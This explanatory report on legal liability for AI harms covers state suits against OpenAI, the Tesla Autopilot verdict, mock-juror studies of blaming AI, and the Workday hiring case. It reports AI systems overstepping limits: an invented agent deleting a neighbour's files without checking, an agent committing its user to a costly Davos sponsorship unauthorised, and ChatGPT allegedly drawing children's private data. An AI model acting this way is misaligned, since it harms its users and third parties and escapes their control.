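On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It is suing under common law and the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Stan reports that the attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable and that penalties could run into billions of dollars.

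That act lets the attorney general seek damages for consumers, but it excludes claims for personal injury or death, so bereaved families can't expect much from it. Someone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT for a year might get back $240 at most, and a family whose child used the free version paid nothing that OpenAI could refund.

On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. OpenAI disputes the allegations and points to ChatGPT for Teens, a version released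 in August with parental controls and break reminders.

The eight states have the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Clopton argued that extra enforcers help most when they differ from one another, and these states differ mainly in which judges hear their cases. The shared legal theory could fail in all eight courts if it is wrong, but if it is sound, one judge's mistake would not end the other cases.

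Nine states and many private lawyers are now pursuing one rich company, as Dishman would have predicted. Still, the states could help the families, because attorneys general can investigate at public expense and any documents that come out could show what OpenAI knew about the risks. A family suing over a failure to warn needs that evidence. A settlement in which OpenAI admits nothing and the documents stay sealed would help future users if it changed ChatGPT, but it would do little for people already injured.

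### Payment for children's data

The proposed class action comes closest to offering many people money without individual proof of injury. A Hawaii mother filed it on 13 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her children, aged 12 and 16, to share photos and details about their health and relationships. OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The family's lawyer objects that OpenAI treats a child's click on a "Continue" button as proof of that permission.

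The class would cover people in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18 and have given data to ChatGPT since November 2022. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the mother wants each member to receive a share of OpenAI's equity, or the cash equivalent, based on how much of their data the company collected. A teenager who used ChatGPT heavily without harm could therefore receive more than one who was badly hurt after using it briefly.

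The court has not yet approved the class. If it does and OpenAI settles, the release could cover injury claims as well as data claims, because defendants usually want a settlement to end as many related claims as possible. An American teenager who died after using ChatGPT could belong to this class, so his parents would need to read the notice and opt out if the release threatened their own suit.

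## Dividing the blame: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and experiments with mock jurors

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put two thirds of the blame for a fatal crash on the driver and one third on Tesla, which had designed the car's Autopilot system (*Benavides v. Tesla*). No jury has yet divided the blame for a death between ChatGPT and the person who was using it.

### The crash and the case against Tesla

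On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot helps steer the car and control its speed, but the driver is supposed to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

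McGee drove badly enough that Tesla could plausibly blame him for the whole crash. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that he was speeding through a stop sign with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The victims' lawyers could concede McGee's mistake and still argue that a better design would have kept it from hurting anyone. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the lawyers said the car should have had. One would have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road, another would have used a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

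The plaintiffs also needed to show what the car had detected. Tesla had told them that some of the crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after the trial for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, though Tesla notes in its motion that she had earlier found no bad faith. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast interview that the car had detected the parked SUV with its vision system but had neither alerted McGee nor braked. The victims might have lost their claim against Tesla without that evidence.

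### Who bears the driver's share

The jury valued the harm at $129 million: $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. It found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Florida still lets jurors assign fault to someone who is not a defendant.

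Florida abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases in 2006, so Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation, $42.6 million. McGee's share is the other $86.4 million, far more than most drivers could pay. The amount of his settlement isn't public, so the table uses a hypothetical $1 million. It leaves out punitive damages.

| Rule | Tesla owes | Victims receive in all | Loss left unpaid |
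|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability (Florida's rule) | $42.6 million | $43.6 million | $85.4 million |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault | $42.6 million | $43.6 million | $85.4 million |
| Joint and several liability | $128 million | $129 million | $0 |

Under several liability, then, two people whom the jury did not blame bear nearly all of the driver's share. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would bear it, since it would be very unlikely to recover $86 million from McGee. The last row assumes that the court subtracts the sum McGee paid. If the court subtracted his share of the fault instead, the victims would get the same $42.6 million from Tesla as under several liability, and they would have been worse off for settling with him first.

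Tesla responds that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" and that Angulo was entitled to full compensation from McGee. This is a reasonable objection to making a company that is one third at fault pay for everything. But Angulo could collect from McGee only what McGee's savings and insurance would cover, so Tesla has explained who ought to pay but not how Angulo would get the money.

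A driver who sued over the same crash would recover much less than a bystander. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been badly hurt, lost $10 million and sued Tesla, then with 67 per cent of the fault he would have received $3.3 million in a state that simply deducts the claimant's share. He would have received nothing in most states, because they bar claimants who are mostly to blame. Florida adopted such a bar in 2023.

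### Punitive damages cover the gap, if they survive

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs receive that money too, so the judgment of nearly $243 million exceeds their whole loss. Whether Tesla's payment covers the harm therefore depends on the outcome of the appeal over punitive damages.

Tesla wants the appeal court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. As a fallback, it argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation.

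| Result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Cap equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

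Only the first two results would cover the $129 million loss. The cap on punitive damages depends heavily on the jury's division of fault. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, which would leave the punitive award untouched. On Tesla's reading, the cap is three times its 33 per cent share, or $127.7 million. Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee would then reduce both the victims' compensation from Tesla and the cap.

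Tesla's supporters also use the driver's share of the blame to argue against any punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) says the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Tesla says the facts are essentially the same, so the federal courts must follow that decision.

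Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla that July. The appeal was still pending then, more than seven years after the crash. Florida legislators had considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. The bill failed in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

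Before the trial, Tesla refused the victims' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If the victims keep their compensatory damages but lose the punitive damages, they will receive less than they offered to accept.

### When people blame the AI itself

The Miami jurors could divide fault only between McGee and Tesla, so they could not assign any to Autopilot. Research on how people would judge the machine is mixed. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In 2021, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

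Jurors who privately blame the machine must put that blame somewhere else on the verdict form. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes in an experiment with 199 Americans, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, which gave 398 sets of answers. Every case had a victim who lost $100,000, a person who used a generative AI system, and the company that developed and deployed it:

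- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared the recordings online. A scammer used one to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her, and he sent the scammer the money.
- A man asked a friend for help with losing weight. The friend passed on an AI diet plan and added his own advice to fast. The man ignored the plan's warning about kidney conditions, and fasting put him in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished manuscript to a chatbot. The company trained its model on the file, other users extracted long passages, and the publisher cancelled the book deal.
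- A restaurant owner gave an AI agent the password to a server and told it to speed up his website. The agent deleted files that belonged to a neighbour's shop.

The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how their percentages would affect what the victim received, and could revise them.

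In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in about 40 per cent of answers on the leaked manuscript and 37 per cent on the deleted files, but in only 16 per cent on the fake kidnapping and 10 per cent on the diet. In the last two cases, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the facts so that the company did not cause the harm. People who thought of AI systems as having plans or feelings were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

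Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave the AI agent 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the files, partly because it hadn't checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. In a real trial, jurors would have to assign that 65 per cent to someone else.

### Two ways to measure where the blame went

Three participants (P167, P099 and P033) divided the blame over the manuscript in the same way: 10 per cent to the novelist, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the editor and 15 per cent to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they had 15 percentage points to reassign.

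P167 gave all 15 points to the company, which left the novelist with 10 per cent of the fault, the company with 55 and the editor with 35. Nguyen and colleagues use this as their absolute benchmark. It treats the AI like an employee, whose share of the fault normally falls on the employer.

P099 kept the other three shares in roughly the same proportions and scaled them up to 100, which gave 12, 47 and 41 per cent. These shares match the proportional benchmark. For example, the company's 40 points out of the remaining 85 become 47 out of 100. Eight points of the AI's blame leaked to the novelist and the editor by the absolute measure, but none did by the proportional measure.

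P033 assigned 25 per cent of the blame to the novelist, 30 to the company and 45 to the editor. The company's share fell even though its AI's blame had to be reassigned to someone, which is leakage by either measure.

The table turns these answers into money for the novelist, who lost $100,000. Each row deducts the novelist's own share first.

| Participant | Novelist / company / editor | Both can pay | Editor has no money, several liability | Editor has no money, joint liability only from 51 per cent | Editor has no money, joint and several liability |
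|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If both defendants can pay, the novelist gets $15,000 less under P033's division of fault than under P167's. If liability is several and the editor has no money, the difference grows to $25,000. Under the common compromise, only a defendant with most of the fault owes the full sum, so a small shift in fault can greatly change what the novelist receives. P099 gave the company only 8 points less fault than P167 did, but this put the company below the 51 per cent threshold and cost the novelist $43,000. In a state where any fault on the claimant's part bars a claim, the novelist would get nothing under any of these three jurors' divisions.

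Across the study, 97 answers gave the AI some of the fault. By the absolute measure, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of them, or 73 per cent. It went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent. (That measure leaves out two people who had blamed the AI for everything, because they had given the others no shares to scale up.)

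The 73 per cent figure depends on the moral premise that the company ought to absorb all of the blame for its AI. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for this premise without fully committing to it. The proportional benchmark assumes less and matches how American courts and statutes often treat the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Both percentages cover only the answers that blamed the AI. Of all 389 answers that passed the study's attention check, 18 per cent showed leakage by the absolute measure and 7 per cent by the proportional one.

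Even the 7 per cent may be slightly high, because some people might have changed their percentages anyway after thinking about the case for longer. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so no comparison group answered the same question twice without that information.

### What jurors did when they saw the money

In the last phase, participants received information that real jurors seldom get. A third of them, chosen at random, learned two simple rules: the victim's share of the blame is deducted from the award, and each defendant pays only its own share. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold, such as the rule that denies compensation to any victim who is even 1 per cent at fault. As participants typed, an on-screen calculator showed what the victim could collect.

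Very few participants moved their answers across a threshold. Among those who had learned of one, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which had not heard of the thresholds, 3 of 131 answers crossed one. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

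Moving a share of the blame across a rule's threshold can greatly increase what the victim can collect. One participant cut the shop owner's share of the blame for the deleted files from 50 to 49 per cent and gave almost the same reasons as before. Under the rule that participant had learned, the change raised the most the owner could recover from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10 per cent to exactly 51, which made the company liable for the novelist's whole award. The most the novelist could collect from the company rose from $10,000 to $95,000. The participant assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, which the case description did not say. None of the participants who explained moving a share across a threshold mentioned the rule or the money.

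This is fairly good evidence that most people don't adjust their findings to reach a payment. The evidence is weaker for some rules than for others, because people can only be tempted to adjust an answer that is already near a rule's threshold. Only 23 per cent of the relevant answers were close enough to test the rule that bars any victim with some fault, compared with 88 per cent for joint and several liability. Real verdicts, however, suggest that some juries do respond to thresholds. Best and Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to put more than half of the blame on the victim in states where doing so ended the claim. They compared different states, so something other than the rule might explain the difference.

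### The case for a joint-liability exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose that states make an exception to several liability for generative AI. If two or more parties carelessly deploy or use such a system and cause a single unintended harm, the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but already make exceptions for some kinds of toxic pollution. Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share.

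The exception would help most when blame has shifted from a company to a user who can't pay. With P033's percentages and a penniless editor, it would raise the novelist's payment from $30,000 to $75,000. It could not reverse the 15 points of blame that P033 shifted to the novelist, because joint and several liability applies only after the court has deducted the victim's own share. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI shifted blame only to the victim by the absolute measure, and the exception would not help those victims. It also would not help if the jury assigned the company no fault.

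A company with a small share of the blame could have to pay for a user's much larger share. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could burden small AI firms and slow them down, but think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm is worth it. They also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company just to make it pay. Their experiment supports this only partly, because participants weren't told whether the user had any money and so never had to choose between blaming the company and knowingly leaving a victim unpaid. Real jurors may guess that a user such as a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company.

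Connecticut and Oregon use some form of a middle course. If one party can't pay, the others share the shortfall in proportion to their fault, including the victim if she was partly to blame. With P033's percentages, the novelist would receive about $54,500. In the Benavides case, this rule would work like joint and several liability, because the victims were not at fault and Tesla was the only other party.

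Lawmakers have paid more attention to what defendants may argue. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence. This could keep a company from telling jurors that the machine acted alone. But the mock jurors who blamed the AI did so without a lawyer suggesting it, so the law may not prevent leakage.

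Yao proposes that courts rely on the log of what the user asked for and what the AI system did. In one incident, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A log could show that he had authorised the emails but had not seen the sponsorship deal before the agent agreed to it. It would give jurors evidence to rely on, instead of intuition alone, when they assign percentages of blame, as the recovered crash data did in Miami.

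It is uncertain how well the experiment predicts real verdicts. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which most American adults lack, and had passed a test on the meaning of legal fault. Each case was one paragraph long, with no witnesses or lawyers. Most importantly, participants decided alone, whereas the jury in the Benavides case deliberated for about seven hours, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Other jurors might have talked P033 out of blaming the novelist more, or they might have come to agree with P033.

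### When a doctor disagrees with the software

In the invented cases, the AI's user was a member of the public. When the user is a professional, what the AI reported can change how people judge the professional's mistake. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan, which was a brain bleed for about half of them and lung cancer for the rest.

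Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the problem, and whether the jurors learned the AI's error rate. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
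|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and seldom misses such problems | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but often raises false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the problem and the radiologist had overruled it, support for the patient was higher than with no AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the cancer case. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when something goes wrong. This may help the patient, though, because a doctor usually has malpractice insurance and the AI's output is evidence that someone could have seen the tumour.

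Telling mock jurors about false alarms largely removed that effect in the brain bleed case. It made a smaller difference in the cancer case, and that difference could have been due to chance. A lawyer for the radiologist would therefore want jurors to hear how often the tool is wrong, and a lawyer for the patient might prefer that they didn't.

Participants in this study judged only the radiologist, with no developer or hospital to share the blame, and they answered yes or no rather than giving a percentage. The study shows that the AI's output can change whether people think a doctor was careless, but not how a jury would divide fault between the doctor and the company. Like those in the other experiment, the participants decided alone after reading a short description.

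Ruth is in the less favourable position, because the tool and her radiologist both missed the tumour. In the cancer case, mock jurors' support for the patient barely changed when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist. But the hospital could also show that the tool rarely misses a tumour, and support was lower among mock jurors who had read about a low miss rate, with a clear drop in the brain-bleed case. The same low rate would help the developer argue that its design was reasonably safe, so it could weaken Ruth's claims against both the hospital and the developer.

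## Automated hiring: employer and software vendor each point to the other

An employer and its software vendor can each blame the other for a rejected job application, just as a hospital and a developer can for a missed tumour. Suppose Ruth, now 58 and recovered from cancer, applies online for 40 jobs with a CV that has a 14-month gap from her treatment. All 40 employers turn her down, some within minutes.

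Three federal laws might help Ruth. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring on grounds such as race and sex. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who have a disability or a history of one. Most states have similar laws. She doesn't always have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because hiring cases can also use disparate impact, the theory behind many cases against lending models.

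### Laws written for employers

Congress wrote these laws assuming that employers would choose their own staff. The laws cover employers, trade unions and employment agencies, which find workers for employers. A company that only sells software is none of these in the ordinary sense.

Ruth can still sue the employers, since an employer is responsible for its selection method even if it bought it from someone else. But she would need up to 40 lawsuits, and each employer has only its own hiring data and may know little about how the software scores people.

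The gap is wider for deliberate discrimination. If a vendor secretly built its tool to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the employers using it would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor would not be an employer. There might then be nobody liable for intentional discrimination, even though several statutes ban it. The Northern District of California (2024) seems to have had a similar worry when it asked both sides in the leading case, in writing, whether "any entity" would be liable for an intentional act.

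### Mobley v. Workday

The plaintiff in that case, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

Mobley's first complaint described Workday as an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in January 2024 but let him try again, and he returned with two more theories, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In July 2024 Lin allowed one of them to proceed. All three federal laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer, and she held that Workday could be an agent if, as he alleged, its customers had delegated to it their traditional function of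 rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that she relied on the wording of the statutes and on a 1984 appeals court decision that an agent with delegated functions can be independently liable.

Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims for lack of supporting facts but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The agent theory still narrows the gap for deliberate discrimination, because a victim with evidence of intent could now sue the vendor that built the biased tool. It also gives someone like Ruth a single defendant that may hold data on all 40 applications.

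Not every vendor is an agent. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet only carries out the employer's instruction, whereas Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process". Tools that rank candidates for a human recruiter fall in between. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the ranking, and as a toolmaker if they use it as one input among several. This distinction is sensible, but an applicant can't tell which category applies without evidence of how recruiters behaved.

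Applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in January 2026 avoided the problem by using credit-reporting law. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. They do not have to prove discrimination, and for a wilful violation the federal statute allows $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss, though this is much less than a lost salary.

### What happened when the federal agency withdrew

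The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley's agent theory in April 2024. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website, and the April 2025 executive order directed it to move away from disparate impact altogether.

Mobley's case continued. Lin had accepted the agent theory without mentioning the EEOC's brief, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, and Chang argues that the theory rests on the statutes' text and ordinary agency law, which no federal agency can withdraw. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer federal cases and more private and state ones. These other routes are a useful backup, though so far they depend on the rulings of one trial judge.

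### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. A collective action is like a class action, except that each person has to opt in. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the collective may include millions of people. Just over 15,000 have joined. Even if only two million were eligible, fewer than one in 100 have joined. That is still a far higher rate than among victims of food poisoning.

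The age claim could fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. HR Dive (2026) reported that Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court later disagrees with her, all 15,000 could lose their federal age claims.

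California law provides a partial backup. In June 2026 Lin let state-law claims proceed after the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and controls the tools from its California headquarters. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Workday had objected to applying California law to people outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere. Since October 2025 California's regulations have also defined an employer's agent to include someone who uses an automated system to perform a traditional employer function.

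Another plaintiff, who had survived cancer and had asthma, has a case close to Ruth's. Lin dismissed that plaintiff's disability claim in March because the complaint didn't explain how the software disadvantaged her. The amended complaint alleges that the tools use data often associated with illness, such as career breaks and medical leave. If Ruth's 14-month gap lowered her scores, she too would need evidence of how the software used such data.

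The applicants are still far from being compensated. Under the federal laws, a successful disparate-impact claim can recover lost pay but generally not damages for distress. Lost pay is hard to calculate when a tool wrongly removes 20 applicants for one job, because only one of them could have been hired. Lin certified the collective because its members allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. That is enough to group their claims, but it doesn't establish what any of them lost.

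### Each firm says it lacked control

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 2026 filings, which ask Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for claims that also cover race, sex and disability. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Their recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it acted as the employer's agent.

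The vendor also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison can't show whether older people did worse where the AI was on, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The missing ages are a more serious problem, because a claim against the employers would need them too.

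Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 15,000 would have to sue individually if Workday wins on the age claim. Few would find it worthwhile to sue over one lost chance at a job.

Employers also object that they cannot see what a vendor puts into its model. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado would presume an employer knows where its vendor's data came from. Both objections are partly true, since the vendor doesn't choose whom to hire and the employer doesn't choose how the model weighs a career gap. But if a court accepted both as defences, the applicant would have no one to claim against. Connecticut has partly prevented this by barring employers, since October 2026,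 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Vendors can also complain of duplicate liability, since employers are already liable for the same decision. Ruth can recover her lost pay only once, so a second defendant does not double the damages, though it does add legal costs. Chang adds that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades and stayed in business. Unlike Workday, however, a recruiter usually knows which candidates it has turned away and why.

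### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the new law drops this duty and leaves algorithmic discrimination to the state's existing anti-discrimination law. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

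Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* confirms that either a developer or a deployer may be liable under state discrimination law when an automated tool materially influenced a decision. The court must then divide responsibility between them according to "their relative fault for the violation". It can't assign any fault to the applicant unless existing law already allows that, which gives applicants some protection from the blame-shifting seen among mock jurors.

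The section's text is less absolute than its heading, which includes the words "no joint and several liability". The text creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". Colorado's general rule for injury claims is several liability, with an exception for defendants who deliberately pursue a common plan. It is unclear whether courts will apply that rule to discrimination claims.

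Suppose one Colorado employer's rejection cost Ruth $50,000 in pay, and the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the vendor and 40 per cent to the employer. In the last row of the table, the employer instead used the tool for a purpose the vendor never intended or marketed. The vendor is then not liable under this section, and the employer presumably bears all the fault.

| Who can pay | Ruth receives under several liability | Ruth receives under joint and several liability |
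|---|---|---|
| Both firms | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the employer | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the vendor | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the vendor, but the employer misused the tool | $0 | $0 |

Overlap with federal law could help her in the second row's scenario. Colorado divides fault only in state discrimination claims, so she may be able to recover all her lost pay from the employer by adding a federal claim.

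### What the firms' contract changes

Vendors and employers can also divide the cost by contract. Chang notes that Workday, which has more than 10,000 customers, already negotiates indemnities with them. A contract may also cap what the vendor owes the employer, for example at one year's fees.

In a state with joint and several liability, Ruth could recover the same $50,000 loss in full from either the employer or the vendor. If she collects from the employer, it can then seek the vendor's $30,000 share. If their contract caps the vendor's liability at $12,000, the employer bears the other $38,000. The cap doesn't limit what Ruth can collect from the vendor, because she never agreed to it. If the employer had promised to indemnify the vendor, the employer would bear the whole loss, and Ruth would still receive $50,000.

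Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment because they regarded it as mainly a matter for contracts between companies. That approach works if both companies can pay. If one can't, an indemnity may determine whether there is any money for the victim.

Colorado's law voids clauses that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory acts. An exception lets a developer keep its indemnity if the deployer misused the tool and the developer had supplied the required documentation. The ban makes each firm answer for its own conduct, but it could leave Ruth worse off if the vendor owes her $30,000 and is insolvent, because an indemnity from a rich employer might have helped to pay her. Insurance is still allowed and could also help to pay her. Other commercial terms remain enforceable, so a liability cap may survive, though an employer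 could argue that a very low cap has the effect of an indemnity.

### Applicants who never find out

Mobley suspected software because the rejections came so fast. An applicant who gets a form letter three weeks later has no such clue. That one gap in her knowledge keeps her from suing the employer or the vendor, complaining to the EEOC, or joining a collective action that concerns her.

Colorado's law partly fixes this. From January 2027, an employer must give notice that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the tool played and how to ask for the tool's name, version and developer. The employer and the vendor must both keep relevant records for at least three years. Ruth had no similar rights when a tool misread her scan.

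The duty applies only if the tool materially influenced the decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether it did. Draft rules from October 2026 would presume influence whenever a reviewer saw the tool's output about an applicant and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objects that this would cover a recruiter who reached the same view independently. The objection is fair, but without some presumption an employer could decide that the score hadn't mattered and send no notice. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, and an applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to know she has anything to report.

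California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, are narrower because they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid them if a trained person reviews the tool's output and other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The applicant may then never learn that a score influenced the reviewer's opinion of her.

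Even a full notice would cover only Ruth's own application, but she would need other applicants' results to show disparate impact, as with the refused loan. Federal law also usually gives a rejected applicant only 180 or 300 days to complain to the EEOC, depending on the state. If a journalist exposes a biased tool two years after her rejection, she will probably be too late to file a complaint.

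## The European Union's product liability directive and the withdrawn AI liability directive

Rejected job applicants in the European Union face a similar problem of proof. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed two directives to make it easier to get compensation for harm from AI. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve through its own laws. The first proposal updated a 1985 law that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The second, the AI liability directive, would have helped people who must prove that someone was at fault.

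The product liability directive became law in 2024, but the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. People in the EU therefore have much stronger claims for some AI harms but no new help in claiming for others.

### Who has to pay, and for what

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. This settles a question in the EU that American courts are still debating. The directive also covers free products if a business supplies them commercially.

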